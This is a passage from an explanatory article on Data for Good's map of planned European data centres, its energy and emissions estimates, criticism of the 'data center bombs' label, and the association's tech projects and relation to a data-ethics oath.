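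They found 2,129 data centres in service, with a capacity of about 15 gigawatts, and 817 announced projects that would add 102 gigawatts (Kloetzli, 2026, *« Data center bombs »*). Half of the working centres are smaller than 3 megawatts, while half of the new projects exceed 60. If companies built all the projects, Europe's data centres would use 656 TWh a year instead of 77, or 8.5 times as much. Investigate Europe's own article, *Europe's data centre plans could hike electricity use tenfold, erasing renewable gains* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), puts the increase at tenfold and estimates that annual emissions would rise from 17 million tonnes to around 130 million.

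These numbers describe what companies have announced, and Schmidt and Joyner say that the full list is unlikely to be completed. The figure of 656 TWh is about two-thirds of what the energy agency expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030, which suggests how unlikely this is. The map is more useful for showing where large projects are planned and how much bigger they are than existing ones. Welgryn, by then the association's secretary general, told journalists that the figures were estimates but provided information that previously "did not exist at all".

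The name is harder to defend. It comes from "carbon bombs", oil and gas projects that would each release more than a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the estimated rate, all 817 data centres together would need almost nine years to emit that much. Kloetzli concedes that the data centres and the carbon bombs are far from the same scale. In the podcast interview, Welgryn had said that campaign groups sometimes need a "shock figure" to be credible, and that finding such figures was a growing part of Data for Good's work. The risk is that people will repeat the figure without its conditions, as happened with the 50,000 barrels.

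According to *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* (Jahangir, 2026), more than 100 groups in 15 European countries had planned protests the month before to demand a moratorium on new data centres. In the interview, Welgryn instead called for a country to decide together what it needed AI for, which might still mean building some data centres.

### Why it still builds tools

Data for Good still makes technology. For Bloom, which campaigns to protect the oceans, its volunteers built a database that tracks the world's 1,700 largest fishing vessels in real time and helps detect when they enter marine protected areas. For Canopée, a forest protection group, they made a tool that helps volunteers spot abusive clear-cutting sooner so they can intervene.

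Welgryn justifies this work by the order of decisions. A partner that knows its subject brings a problem, and the volunteers then ask what a tool would change locally and socially. She says they always treat the technology as one part of a larger effort by people, never as a solution in itself. This is consistent with what she asks of the state, but Data for Good and its partners choose these projects themselves, without the collective decision she wants for AI in general. Her best defence is that a database of ships places far smaller demands on everyone else than a gigawatt data centre does.

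### How much of this comes from the oath?

Welgryn never mentions the oath in the interview. She knew of it, since she co-wrote the white paper's foreword, which mentions it. The campaign shares the oath's basic idea that people who build technology are responsible for its effects, but differs from the oath in taking up Romain Boucher's question of whether a project should exist at all.

She preferred political choices to individual advice, which resembles the objection that oaths give individual answers to systemic problems. But she was answering a question about consumers' habits, not professional ethics, and a data scientist could sign the oath and lobby against Article 15 without contradiction. Nothing she said shows that Data for Good had given up on the oath. It is unclear whether the association still promotes it or accepts signatures.
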